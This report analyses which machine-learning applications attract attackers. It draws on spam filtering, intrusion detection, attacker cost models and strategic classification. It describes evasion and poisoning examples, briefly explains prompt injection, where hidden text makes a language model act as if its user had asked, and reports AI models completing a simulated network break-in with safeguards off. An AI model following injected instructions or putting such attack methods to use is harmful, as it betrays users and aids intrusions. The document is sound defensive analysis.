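# Which Applications of Machine Learning Attract Attackers: Lessons from Spam Filtering and Intrusion Detection

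## What spam filtering and intrusion detection taught about learning under attack

In machine learning, an algorithm fits a decision rule to examples, so no programmer has to write the rule. Email providers use it to separate spam from wanted mail, and network operators use it to pick out break-ins from ordinary traffic. In both jobs, attackers lose money or access whenever the software works well, and spammers in particular have put a lot of effort into evading it. The study of learning under this kind of pressure, called adversarial machine learning, developed mostly around spam filters, intrusion detectors and virus scanners. Machine learning now also guides decisions in banks, hospitals and online shops. It is not obvious which of those decisions people will bother to manipulate, and spam filtering and intrusion detection are the best places to look for clues.

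### Learned classifiers and their errors

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, and security applications mostly need only two, malicious and benign. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes a simple example, the spam filter SpamBayes. In training, SpamBayes counts how often each word appears in messages that someone has labelled as spam and in messages labelled as wanted. From these counts it computes a score for each word, which estimates the probability that a message containing the word is spam. To classify a new message, it uses a standard statistical test to combine the scores of the message's words, then compares the result with two thresholds. It labels high-scoring messages "spam", low-scoring ones "ham" (wanted mail) and those in between "unsure". The table of word scores is the learned component, the part of the system whose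 behaviour comes from data, while the software that fetches and displays the mail is ordinary code.

Other learning algorithms follow the same two stages. In training, the algorithm searches a family of candidate rules for the one with the smallest total error on the training examples, usually with a penalty on complicated rules. The system then applies that rule to unlabelled inputs. This makes sense only if future inputs resemble past ones, an assumption statisticians call stationarity, and an attacker who controls some of the inputs can deliberately violate that assumption.

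Intrusion detection traditionally relied on rules that experts wrote to describe normal behaviour and known intrusions. These rules often missed new kinds of attack, and *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) gives this as the reason for the interest in learned detectors. Some learned detectors train on labelled examples of both normal traffic and intrusions, while others train only on normal traffic and flag whatever differs too much from it. A detector may also keep retraining on the traffic that passes through it to keep up as the network changes, but this gives outsiders, whose traffic is part of that stream, repeated chances to influence what it learns.

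Classifiers make two kinds of error. A false negative is a malicious input that passes as benign, such as a spam message in the inbox or a break-in that raises no alarm. A false positive is a benign input flagged as malicious, such as a customer's order in the spam folder or a legitimate connection that the network refuses. The harm each error does differs between a mailbox and a network, and different attackers want different errors. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) contrasts a virus author, who needs a false negative, with an unscrupulous merchant, who wants false positives that block a competitor's web traffic as an intrusion.

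### Evasion, poisoning and threat models

Evasion means changing an input so that a trained model misjudges it, without changing the model. A spammer evades a filter by misspelling words typical of spam, replacing them with rarer synonyms, or adding words common in wanted mail but rare in spam. In intrusion detection, Fogla and Lee showed in 2006 how an intruder could encrypt attack traffic so that its statistics matched those of the normal traffic a detector had learned from.

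Poisoning means influencing a model's training data so that the model later misjudges inputs. The 2010 paper by Barreno and colleagues gives a toy example. A spammer plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" Beforehand, he sends the same words in another order: "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that checks only which words appear cannot tell the two apart. If it retrains with the harmless message labeled as wanted mail, it treats those words as less suspicious, and the later pitch is more likely to get through. The attack fails if the filter does not retrain before the campaign starts, and a word as strongly associated with spam as "Viagra" is hard to make less suspicious this way.

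Autograph was a system that wrote its own rules for blocking computer worms. It first looked for machines that behaved as if infected, mainly by scanning the network, and then derived blocking rules from the traffic those machines sent. Chung and Mok worked out how to use this against the network's own users. An attacking machine scans the network so that Autograph marks it as infected, then sends packets that imitate legitimate requests to a chosen service. Autograph derives a rule from these packets, and the rule blocks the real requests too. Huang and colleagues obtained comparable results in experiments on SpamBayes and on a detector of unusual network traffic.

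Prompt injection is a newer way to mislead a learned component. An attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document so that a language model reading it will act on them as if they came from its user. The older terms "evasion" and "data poisoning" are still in use. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes them among its key terms, along with "privacy breach" and "abuse".

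Before asking whether any such attack is likely, an analyst has to write a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge, abilities and limits. For a spam filter, the threat model might describe a spammer who wants to get advertisements into inboxes. He knows how the filter learns but has not seen the recipient's mail, and he can send any message but cannot choose its label in training. For a network detector, it might describe an attacker who wants to flood a connection without raising an alarm. He knows which detection method the provider uses and can add his own traffic while the detector trains, but routers along the way may alter or reorder his packets.

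Barreno and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and often part of the training data, and they say they would rather overestimate him than underestimate him. This approach is sound for designing defences but less useful for predicting attacks, since a real attacker may know far less and may have better uses for his time.

### A taxonomy of attacks

The 2006 and 2010 papers sort attacks by three properties, and most later work uses some version of the scheme.

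*Influence* describes whether an attack alters training. A causative attack, which other authors call poisoning, changes the data from which the model learns. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and works only through the model's inputs. The term "exploratory" is a little misleading because in 2006 it referred mostly to probing a learner for information, while the 2010 definition covers any exploitation of the model's existing mistakes, including evasion.

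*Security violation* is the kind of harm an attack causes. In an integrity attack, malicious inputs get through as false negatives. An availability attack makes the system unusable, generally by causing it to block too many legitimate inputs. In 2011, Huang and colleagues added privacy attacks, in which the attacker uses the model's responses to infer confidential information that went into training. They treated privacy separately, which makes sense because a privacy attack can succeed without the model making a wrong decision.

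*Specificity* is the degree to which an attacker needs a particular outcome. A targeted attacker needs one message delivered or one service blocked, while an indiscriminate attacker will accept any error of the right kind. This affects how much work an attack takes. A spammer with many variants of a message can send them all and keep whichever gets through, but someone who must deliver one exact text cannot.

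Influence and security violation together give four combinations (leaving privacy aside), and each has examples from both applications.

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| **Causative** | A spammer sends harmless mail that shares its words with a coming campaign. A worm author plants a distinctive feature in early attacks, so that the detector comes to rely on it, and drops it from later ones. | A spammer mixes everyday words into messages that the filter will train on as spam, and the filter starts to block ordinary mail. Crafted packets lead Autograph to block a legitimate service. |
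| **Exploratory** | A spammer misspells telltale words. An intruder shapes attack traffic to match normal traffic. | A spammer forges the victim's address as the sender, and bounced messages and angry replies swamp the victim's inbox. An intruder forges attacks that seem to come from an innocent machine, which the system then blocks. |

The 2010 paper also formalizes the scheme as a game. The defender first chooses a learning procedure. The attacker then chooses how to generate the inputs that the model will face and, in a causative attack, how to tamper with the training data. Training produces a classifier f, and the outcome of the game is the sum of C(x, f(x), y) over all inputs, where x is the input, f(x) the classifier's verdict, y the true class and C the cost of that combination. A targeted attack concentrates high costs on a few inputs, while an indiscriminate one spreads them widely.

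To simplify their exposition, Barreno and colleagues treat every cost to the defender as a similar benefit to the attacker, and they add that their arguments extend to other cost functions. This is reasonable for working out how badly a model can fail, but it leaves out the attacker's motive. A newsletter that lands in the wrong folder, for example, inconveniences its reader and benefits nobody. Predicting which models people will attack requires modeling the attacker's benefit separately.

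### The question of other applications

The 2006 paper already said that the problem went beyond spam and intrusions, and mentioned other uses of learning such as web services and the monitoring of computer clusters. Researchers discussed the wider question in September 2012 at a week-long workshop at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. Three of the five people who wrote the 2006 paper helped to run it. The centre's summary, *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security* (2012), describes three working groups, which covered how security practitioners already used learning, learning in adversarial settings, and future application domains that would benefit from secure learning. The organisers' manifesto, *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security* (Joseph, Laskov and colleagues, 2013), named several candidates outside traditional computer security, including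 social media spam and plagiarism detection.

A second Dagstuhl seminar met in July 2022, ten years after the first, with Pavel Laskov again among the organisers. In its report, *Security of Machine Learning*, Biggio, Carlini and colleagues observe that most research on attacks used images and sound, and ask which other applications might face similar problems. One working group thought that computer vision had attracted too many papers on very effective attacks, while areas that might appeal more to attackers, such as finance, had received too little attention. The group did not explain what would make finance appealing, and cited only a textbook on machine learning in finance. Another group argued that whether an attack can succeed from the outside within a limited time or budget matters more in practice than whether it can succeed in principle, given unlimited time and full access to the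 model.

These remarks distinguish exploitable models from attractive applications, which the taxonomy does not. A model is exploitable if someone could mislead it, whether or not anyone has a reason to. An application is attractive if someone expects the profit or other benefit of misleading it to outweigh the money and effort required. Laboratory attacks show that a model is exploitable but provide little evidence about whether an application is attractive.

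Spam filters that retrain on incoming mail are open to poisoning, yet Huang and colleagues report that the known attacks by real spammers on deployed filters tend to be evasion, by disguising suspicious words or adding innocent ones. Researchers found poisoning the more compelling subject. Barreno and colleagues noted in 2010 that few people attack learned components merely to cause a denial of service without touching the training data. They suspected that anyone with that aim has more fruitful methods, and conventional denial-of-service attacks are plentiful. Their explanation is plausible, but it is a conjecture that is not based on a survey of attackers.

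An exploitable model can also be safe because attacking it takes too much effort. A 2006 paper by Barreno and colleagues gives the example of a detector that draws a sphere of fixed radius around the average of its training points, accepts everything inside as normal, and retrains on whatever it has accepted. An attacker who wants a certain intrusion to pass places points on the edge of the sphere nearest the intrusion, which moves the centre toward it. Each new point moves the centre less than the one before, because the average already rests on more points. If the detector begins with N points, shifting its centre by D radii takes at least N(e^D − 1) attack points. Starting from 1,000 points, a shift of one radius takes at least about 1,700, two radii about 6,400 and three about 19,000. These figures are for an attacker who knows everything about the detector and supplies all of its new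 data. If legitimate traffic were mixed in, he would presumably need more.

Four factors seem likely to separate applications that attract attackers from those that are only exploitable, and the 2010 paper touches on all of them in passing. The first is what the attacker stands to gain and lose. Barreno and colleagues remark that a heavily disguised advertisement sells less, which limits how far a spammer will go. The second is who has an interest in the model's decisions. The merchant who wants a rival's customers turned away is one example, and others may be ordinary customers or suppliers rather than professional criminals. The third is feedback, which matters because a spammer gains a good deal from seeing whether a disguise worked, and because outsiders can influence the next version of a filter that retrains on their mail. The fourth is the deployer's business case, which covers what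 the model earns, what its errors cost and what defending it would cost. Barreno and colleagues warn that making an algorithm more robust against the worst case generally makes it less effective on average, so protection reduces performance even when nobody is attacking. No published checklist combines these four factors, which this report draws from different authors in security, economics and machine learning.

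## When an attack on a model pays

In 2010 the editors of a journal issue on learning in adversarial environments proposed that adversaries will try to get around machine learning wherever it blocks illegal or unsanctioned activity and someone has an economic incentive. Spam and network intrusion fit this rule. Whether the rule also predicts which other applications attackers will target depends on its premises.

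Under the rule, an application attracts attackers when the model blocks something and somebody would earn money by doing it anyway. Blocking alone is not sufficient, because hardly anyone would spend a day learning to beat an office filter that keeps out chain letters. Blocking is not necessary either. For example, a seller can gain from misleading a model that only ranks products. The incentive matters more, but "incentive" is ambiguous. If it means that a successful attack would bring in money, it is not sufficient, because the attack may cost more than it brings in. If it means a profit after every cost, it comes close to sufficient, but the rule then only restates what makes an application attractive, and the prediction depends entirely on estimating gains and costs.

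Attackers may also try to get past a defence without attacking its learned component. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) describes how spammers reacted to two kinds of defence. In response to blacklists of machines known to send spam, they infected other people's computers, organised them into large networks called botnets, and sent spam through those. In response to filters that examine a message's content, they wrote software that makes every copy different. Only the varied messages are evasion, because the botnets got round a list and did not mislead a model.

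### The profit condition

The Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, makes the costs explicit. He objects to the usual threat model, in which one determined attacker tries everything he knows against one defender. The Internet had two billion users when he wrote, and even two million criminals would have left users outnumbering them a thousand to one. Most users take few precautions and still escape regular harm, so attackers must be choosing whom to attack. An attacker who wants money carries on only while

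E{G} − C > 0

where E{G} is the average gain per attack and C the cost of an attack. The average includes failures. An attack that brings in $1,000 when it works, and works once in 50 attempts, gains $20 on average and loses money if each attempt costs $25. C covers finding victims and turning access into money as well as the attack itself. Herley confines the condition to attackers who want money, so it says nothing about people who mislead a model out of spite or conviction.

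Herley argues that cost is the main limit on attackers, although many writers treat the cost of online crime as too small to matter. If an attack cost nothing, criminals would run it against everyone all the time, and spam would crowd out other traffic. Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives an example of a cost that is easy to overlook. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

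Some attacks avoid this problem because their cost hardly depends on the number of victims. Herley calls an attack scalable when

C(2N) ≪ 2·C(N)

so that attacking twice as many people costs much less than twice as much. Bulk phishing, which uses fraudulent email to obtain passwords, is scalable, and so are viruses that spread by themselves. Any attack that takes separate work on each victim is not, since its cost rises in proportion to N. Herley thinks that most types of attack belong in this group, although the scalable minority produces nearly everything an ordinary user sees. Scalable attacks also have a drawback for the criminal. Anything that reaches millions of people attracts the attention of defenders and of rival criminals.

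### Finding targets worth attacking

An attacker who pays for each target has to choose well. Let d be the target density, the share of possible targets that would repay an attack, and T the success rate he needs to break even. He cannot see who would repay him. He sees only signs such as an address or an occupation. Suppose these signs are L times as common among worthwhile targets as among everyone else. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a person who shows them is worthwhile equals

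d / (d + (1 − d)/L)

which is roughly d × L as long as the answer is small. The attacker needs this to reach T, so L must be at least T/d.

In Herley's example, one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in 20 attacks, so T/d is (1/20)/(1/10,000), or 500. A city of a million people has 100 who are worth attacking. If half of those 100 show the signs, and the signs are 500 times rarer among everyone else, about 1,000 other people show them too. The attacker goes after about 1,050 people to reach 50 who are worth attacking, or one in 21. (Under the exact formula, the ratio must be 526 to reach one in 20.) Few tests discriminate this well. Herley compares this to the mammogram, which after decades of research comes up positive about 14.5 times as often in women who have cancer as in women who do not.

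Another of his figures needs correcting. He says that signs giving a 90% chance of a worthwhile target at a density of 0.01 give only a 0.09% chance at a density of 0.00001, and *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, the version in *Communications of the ACM*, repeats the number. It comes from the approximation d × L, which puts L at 90 but is inaccurate when the chance is as high as 90%. Under the exact formula, L is 891 and the chance at the lower density is about 0.9%, ten times the printed figure. The attacker would find one worthwhile target in about 113 attempts, not one in 1,100. An attacker who needs one success in 20 would still lose money, so the general point holds, but one who needs only one in 200 would make a profit that the printed figure rules out.

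*Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), an earlier paper by the same author, shows that attacking everyone is profitable only if the density of worthwhile targets, d, exceeds C/(G + C), where G now stands for the net gain from a success and C for the loss on a failure. If 1% of people are worthwhile targets, a success has to bring in more than 99 times what a failure costs. Below that threshold the attacker has to use signs to choose targets, and the number of victims falls faster than the density. Suppose the signs rank a worthwhile target above a worthless one 90% of the time, and a success gains nine times what a failure costs. At a density of one in ten, the most profitable plan reaches 82% of the worthwhile targets. At one in a hundred it reaches about 34%, so a tenfold fall in density cuts the number of victims by a factor of about 24.

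Sending the first email of an advance-fee scam to huge numbers of people costs almost nothing, but every reply leads to a long correspondence that the scammer has to conduct by hand. An absurd story about West African riches puts off everyone except the most gullible, so he spends his time on people who are likely to pay. Beating a spam filter would help him less than expected if the extra replies came from sceptics.

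### What one spam campaign earned

Kanich and colleagues measured gain and cost from inside a working botnet called Storm. Its operators used some infected machines to relay orders to others, which sent the spam. In spring 2008 the researchers ran eight relays of their own in a controlled setting and changed the web links in the orders that passed through. Anyone who clicked on one of these links reached the researchers' copy of the spammers' online pharmacy. The copy worked as far as the checkout, where it returned an error message without collecting payment details. The researchers counted each visit to the checkout as a sale. They argued that they did no harm, because Storm would have sent the same messages without them.

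The pharmacy experiment ran for 26 days and covered 347,590,389 emails. Mail servers accepted about 24% of them. The site drew 10,522 visits, excluding automated ones, and 28 people tried to buy something, or one for every 12.4 million emails. Their purchases would have come to $2,731.88, a little over $100 a day. The researchers estimated that their relays handled 1.5% of the network, so Storm's whole pharmacy campaign may have brought in about $7,000 a day.

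The profit was much smaller. Pharmacies of this kind paid spammers a commission of 40% to 50%. At 50%, the sender's share of the measured sales would have been about $1,370, or $3.93 per million emails. Anecdotal reports put the price of hiring someone to send spam at just under $80 per million, so the bill would have been more than $25,000. Hiring a sender would have made sense only at about a twentieth of that price. Since Storm kept sending pharmacy spam anyway, Kanich and colleagues infer that its operators ran the campaign themselves and paid for little beyond the software, perhaps the wages of two or three good programmers. They suspect that margins were thin enough for a new defence to hurt the business.

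The inference about who ran the campaign is indirect, but it is supported by the fact that the botnet's own recruiting emails went to nearly the same mix of addresses. The sales figure is less certain because it rests on only 28 sales, and chance could easily have produced 20 or 40. Kanich and colleagues also warn strongly against applying their rates to other campaigns.

Their test mailboxes show why spammers tried to evade filters. About one in 15,000 of the pharmacy messages reached the inbox at Gmail and about one in 58,000 at Yahoo, while none did at Hotmail. A disguise that raised Gmail's rate to one in 1,000 would have multiplied revenue from Gmail users by nearly 15, if those users responded as before, without adding to the cost of sending.

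### Turning access into money

A spammer who sells pills gets money directly, but many other attackers get something they still have to turn into money. Herley considers this step, monetisation, much harder than it looks. A thief with a stolen bank password can order a transfer, but banks can reverse most transfers once they discover the fraud. The thief therefore recruits a money mule, often someone who does not understand the job. The mule receives the stolen transfer and sends the sum on through a service such as Western Union, whose payments are irreversible. A mule can take one or two transfers before they begin to bounce, so a thief with a million passwords and ten mules can empty perhaps 20 accounts. Herley thinks this is why stolen credentials reportedly sell for a fraction of a penny on the dollar.

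Other stolen goods also sell for little. Criminals who installed malicious software for a fee received about $100 to $180 per thousand infected machines in developed countries, and a botnet that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners $2.7 million. Some spammers avoided both using mules and selling stolen goods by buying a thinly traded share, praising it in bulk email and selling it once the price had risen.

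The supply of money mules limits what an attacker can gain by evading a bank's fraud model. Even someone who could perfectly disguise fraudulent transfers could take only as much as his mules could move. The number of frauds would still depend on the supply of mules, even if the model were highly exploitable.

### Shared filters and bespoke models

Herley writes about passwords and email users, but his condition carries over to learned components if one splits the cost of evasion into two parts. The attacker pays a fixed sum F to find a disguise that works, including whatever he spends on probing the model, and then a small amount c for each input he sends. If he sends N inputs and gains g on each one on average, the attack pays when

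g > c + F/N

A filter that serves millions of people makes N large and F/N tiny. About a sixth of the addresses on Storm's target list were at Gmail, Yahoo or Hotmail, and a disguise that beat one of these providers' filters could work on all of that provider's customers.

Suppose a disguise cost $1,000 to find and doubled the $3.93 that Storm's pharmacy campaign earned per million emails. It would pay for itself after 254 million emails, which the campaign sent in about seven hours if the researchers' 1.5% estimate is right. If the disguise worked only on a filter that one company had trained for itself, and 10,000 pharmacy emails a year reached that filter, it would earn four cents a year.

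A bespoke model may guard something worth much more than a spammer's chance to sell pills. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) argues in the abstract that an attacker who works on one victim at a time reaches far fewer people than one who attacks at scale, so he needs victims of above-average value, and that value has to be visible and concentrated in a few hands. A company's model for approving large payments to suppliers might meet these conditions, but its model for sorting maintenance reports would not.

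Many companies buy the same filtering product or build their internal tools on the same language model, so an attack that works on one may work on the others. If a filter learns from each user's own mail, as SpamBayes can, it differs from one inbox to the next, and a disguise that gets spam past one user's filter is harder to reuse on another's. Similarly, Herley notes that when an operating system arranges a program's memory at random, a scalable attack becomes one that takes separate work on each machine.

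Sharing a filter also helps the defender. A provider that sees the same trick in a million mailboxes has plenty of examples to train on, and once it retrains, the attacker has to pay F again.

### Why attackers use so few weaknesses

Fixed costs help to explain why criminals ignore most of the weaknesses open to them. Citing earlier counts, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, report that attacks on web users relied on about 100 of the 50,000 software vulnerabilities in public databases. In their model an attacker pays a large sum to build an exploit, the code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and very little to keep it working. The exploit earns less as users install patches. The attacker puts off building another one as long as

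C/(rN) > δ/(λ + δ) × Δθ

Here C is the cost of the new exploit, r the revenue per machine and N the number of machines. Users patch at rate λ, and the attacker discounts future income at rate δ. Δθ is the additional share of machines that the new exploit would compromise. A second exploit for the same version of the same program compromises no additional machines, so Δθ is zero and the attacker has no reason to build it.

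The test of this model used about two million records of attacks that Symantec's security products logged on more than a million computers over up to three years. Attackers mostly kept using the same exploits. Even among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% used the same exploit. The clearest exception was a pair of exploits for Internet Explorer 7, but it supported the model because the second exploit's code was little more than a rearrangement of the first's and took almost no effort to make.

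The regression explains only about a tenth of the variation in the number of machines attacked, and the results for server software were mixed. Allodi and colleagues also concede that a shortage of skilled exploit writers could produce much the same pattern.

In *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk*, Allodi (2018) describes a Russian market for attack tools that he had infiltrated. Renting a kit of ready-made exploits for three weeks cost about $700 on average, while exploits sold on their own averaged about $3,000. When the price of an exploit doubled, the odds that attackers used it on a mass scale halved. This correlation comes from a single market with 38 packages on sale, but it is also what one would expect if cost holds attackers back.

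Both studies concern software bugs, and nobody seems to have collected comparable records for errors in models. If the same reasoning holds, spammers will settle on one or two easy disguises and keep using them until the filter learns to catch them. They have no reason to use poisoning while misspelled words still get through, which may be why Huang and colleagues found that known attacks on deployed spam filters tended to be evasion. Criminals probably won't need most of the ways researchers find to fool a model.

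### Whether AI has lowered the cost

Herley gives spear phishing, in which the attacker tailors a fraudulent email to its recipient, as an example of an attack that does not scale. When he wrote, somebody had to look up each recipient and write each message. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) studies emails that language models write from people's public social media posts, and puts the cost of generating each email at $0.002 to $0.004. That figure excludes the cost of sending the emails and of using whatever the victims give away.

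A single email at this price is "financially trivial", as the study says, but a million would cost $2,000 to $4,000, compared with $80 for having a million ordinary spam messages delivered in 2008. Storm's operators would have earned about $49 in commission per sale. At that commission, tailored emails would need one sale per 12,000 to 25,000 recipients to cover the cost of writing them, which is 500 to 1,000 times Storm's rate of one in 12.4 million. That seems unlikely for pills, but much more plausible for a fake invoice that refers to the recipient's actual job and takes thousands of dollars when it succeeds.

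The cost of these emails still rises in proportion to their number, so the attack remains non-scalable by Herley's definition. But the cost per target has fallen, and T falls with it. If a tailored attack takes $50 of labor and a success brings in $1,000, the attacker needs one success in 20 to break even. If the cost drops to 50 cents, one in 2,000 is enough. At a density of one in 10,000, the signs he uses to pick targets then have to be only five times as common among worthwhile targets as in the population as a whole, instead of 500 times. A list of people with a certain job title might be good enough.

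Carlini, Nasr and colleagues argued in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) that language models would change the economics of attacks. Attackers had concentrated on the most widely used software, where one hard-to-find bug exposes millions of people. A language model could instead find thousands of easy bugs in products with only thousands of users each. Carlini and colleagues admitted that some of their attacks were still too expensive to use widely. If their argument holds for learned components, having few users protects a model less, because F falls and the attacker can recover it from a smaller N.

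Cheaper attacks might matter soonest in ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a research prototype in which a language model composes and runs the attack for about $0.70 in model fees per run. Average payouts had passed $2 million by 2025, and gangs preferred a few prominent victims to many small ones. The paper argues that automation would make small victims profitable too, but this is an inference from the running cost of a prototype that collected no ransoms.

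On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published better evidence on automated intrusion, using a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its designers had hardened the network and planted no way in. Without any login credentials, the model had to recover the password hash, a scrambled form of the password, that gives control of the Windows machines in the company's research division.

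Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, and $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

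Several test conditions made the task easier than a real intrusion. AISI disabled the safeguards that stop the public versions of the models from helping with attacks. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no security team watched for alarms. The testers turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it worked badly in the simulation. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal services without first breaking into an outward-facing machine. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

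The models worked without internet access, and AISI thinks a human guide or a bigger budget could improve their results. It called the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers a different set of tests, which used real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top "Elite" category.

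The cost would stay low even if these conditions made success much rarer. If only one run in a thousand succeeded against real networks, an attacker would spend $168,000 on model time for each success, less than a tenth of the average ransom. A small company that could pay only $20,000 would be worth attacking if one run in 119 succeeded, before counting the attacker's other expenses.

The safeguards on public models hinder attackers, but perhaps not for long, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without supervision. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's estimate that such models trail closed ones in cyber ability by four to seven months. If that gap holds, attackers will have something comparable to the Astra models in the first half of 2027. Some already use AI in other ways. The Straits Times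 mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, but doesn't say whether anyone made money from them.

C has therefore fallen sharply for writing messages, and very probably for breaking into networks. None of these measurements includes monetisation. A thief with stolen bank passwords still needs money mules, and there is no comparable figure showing that AI has made them easier to recruit. Ransomware largely avoids this problem because the victim sends the money himself, usually in cryptocurrency, which no bank can recover. Cheaper intrusion should therefore increase the pressure on the detectors that protect small companies from ransomware sooner than on the models that screen bank transfers.

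## People who gain from a changed decision

The thieves, spammers and ransomware gangs in the last section are a small share of the people with a reason to mislead a model. Applicants want loans, parents want school places and shops want a rival to lose customers, and few of these people would call themselves attackers. The taxonomy of Barreno and colleagues sorts attacks by what happens to the model, so it puts a burglar and an applicant who both alter an input in the same category. Predicting who will try to mislead a model requires sorting people by what they gain and what they risk.

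### Four kinds of manipulator

| Who | Gain | Risk | Illegal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal intruder, such as a spammer or thief | Money, or access to sell | Prosecution, loss of machines and accounts | Usually. Most countries outlaw fraud and breaking into computers, and many outlaw some kinds of spam. |
| Strategic user, such as an applicant, customer or supplier | A better decision about their own case | The price of the change, and rejection if the deployer notices | Not if everything the user shows is true. Lying on a loan application is a crime in many countries. |
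| Competitor | Customers who leave a rival | Lawsuits, fines, a ban from the platform | It depends on the method. Fake reviews are unlawful in many places. |
| Person moved by politics, protest or amusement | Attention, a point made, a laugh | Often only a suspended account | Often not, but a break-in is a crime whatever the motive. |

Strategic users differ from fraudsters in being honest, though both may use the same technique. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, define gaming as methods that give an unintended advantage "while not dishonest or against the rules". Their example is a school that notices that children from homes with many books do well, and starts to use the number of books in admissions. Parents can then buy an attic full of books that nobody reads. They have not lied, because the books exist, and they risk only the purchase price.

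Some people don't fit neatly into any of the rows. After local officials in Colombia learned the rule that decided who qualified for a welfare programme, the resulting manipulation came to 7% of the country's health and social security budget, according to research cited in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020). The officials were not the applicants, but presumably they gained goodwill or votes.

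Researchers have studied competitors less than intruders and users. *Rational Adversaries and the Maintenance of Fragility* (2025) describes a "suppressive adversary" whose gain is the gap between how well a system could work and how well it does work. This fits a merchant who wants a rival's filter to turn customers away, but it probably overstates his gain, because other shops also get some of the lost orders. If sabotage drives $10,000 of orders away from one shop and ten equal shops share them, the saboteur gets only $1,000 but bears the whole cost and legal risk. Sabotage should be more tempting where only two or three firms compete.

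### Strategic classification

Hardt and colleagues model the contest between a deployer and its users as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier f. Contestant has features x and may change them to y at a cost c(x, y). Acceptance is worth +1 and rejection −1, so Contestant gains 2 by turning a rejection into an acceptance and makes the change only if some accepted y has c(x, y) < 2. Jury scores a point when its verdict on the changed features matches the true class of the original ones. Jury moves first and can choose f knowing how Contestant will respond, which makes this a Stackelberg game.

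Suppose a loan is worth $2,000 to an applicant, and raising a credit score by one point costs $50 without improving the applicant's ability to repay. The applicant will then buy up to 2,000/50 = 40 points. The lender wants to accept everyone whose original score is 600 or more. If it sets the bar at 600, people who started as low as 561 will buy enough points to qualify. Raising the bar to 640 makes the points worth buying only for people who started above 600 (at exactly 600 an applicant breaks even), so the lender gets the customers it wanted.

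Honest applicants pay for this. Someone who starts at 610 has to spend $1,500 to get a loan worth $2,000 that she already deserved. If applicants are spread evenly between 600 and 640, they spend an average of $1,000 each, and none of it goes to the lender.

The result also depends on everybody facing the same price. Suppose one applicant can buy points at $25 each and another has to pay $100. If both start at 630, they pay nothing under the old bar, but $250 and $1,000 under the new one. If both start at 610, the second would have to spend $3,000 and gives up. Somebody with cheap points can get in from as low as 561, so the higher bar shuts out good customers and admits bad ones. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) shows that, in general, an institution that makes its classifier more robust to gaming widens the gap between what disadvantaged and advantaged groups have to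 pay.

Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to learn a nearly optimal rule, but only for what they call separable costs, which depend on how expensive it is to be in each state, as with the price of a collection of books. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that this makes the move between any two states free in at least one direction. A family with 500 books and no piano could not become a family with a piano and no books for free, nor could the reverse happen for free. For costs in general, Hardt and colleagues prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, which means no efficient method exists unless many other famously hard problems are also easy.

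They tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian site, half of them spam. They guessed how much each change would hurt a spammer, assuming that deleting a link would hurt a lot and adding words would hurt little. Their classifier beat a standard one even with a little gaming and partly wrong guesses. However, they simulated the gaming, so the test could not show whether real spammers behave this way.

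The Kenyan experiment by Björkegren and colleagues tested real people, using an app that recorded how 1,557 participants used their phones. The researchers first paid people to change their habits, to measure how hard each one was to change. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones, and average talk time was easier to change than its variability. Then they offered up to 1,000 shillings to anyone whose phone use made the app guess, for example, that they had a high income. When participants could see the decision rule, standard methods lost 23% of their predictive performance on average, while a method that accounted for how hard each habit was to change lost about 8%. This is good evidence that people respond to incentives roughly as the theory predicts. But the researchers had invited participants to change their behavior to influence the app's guesses, which many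 users in ordinary life would never think to do.

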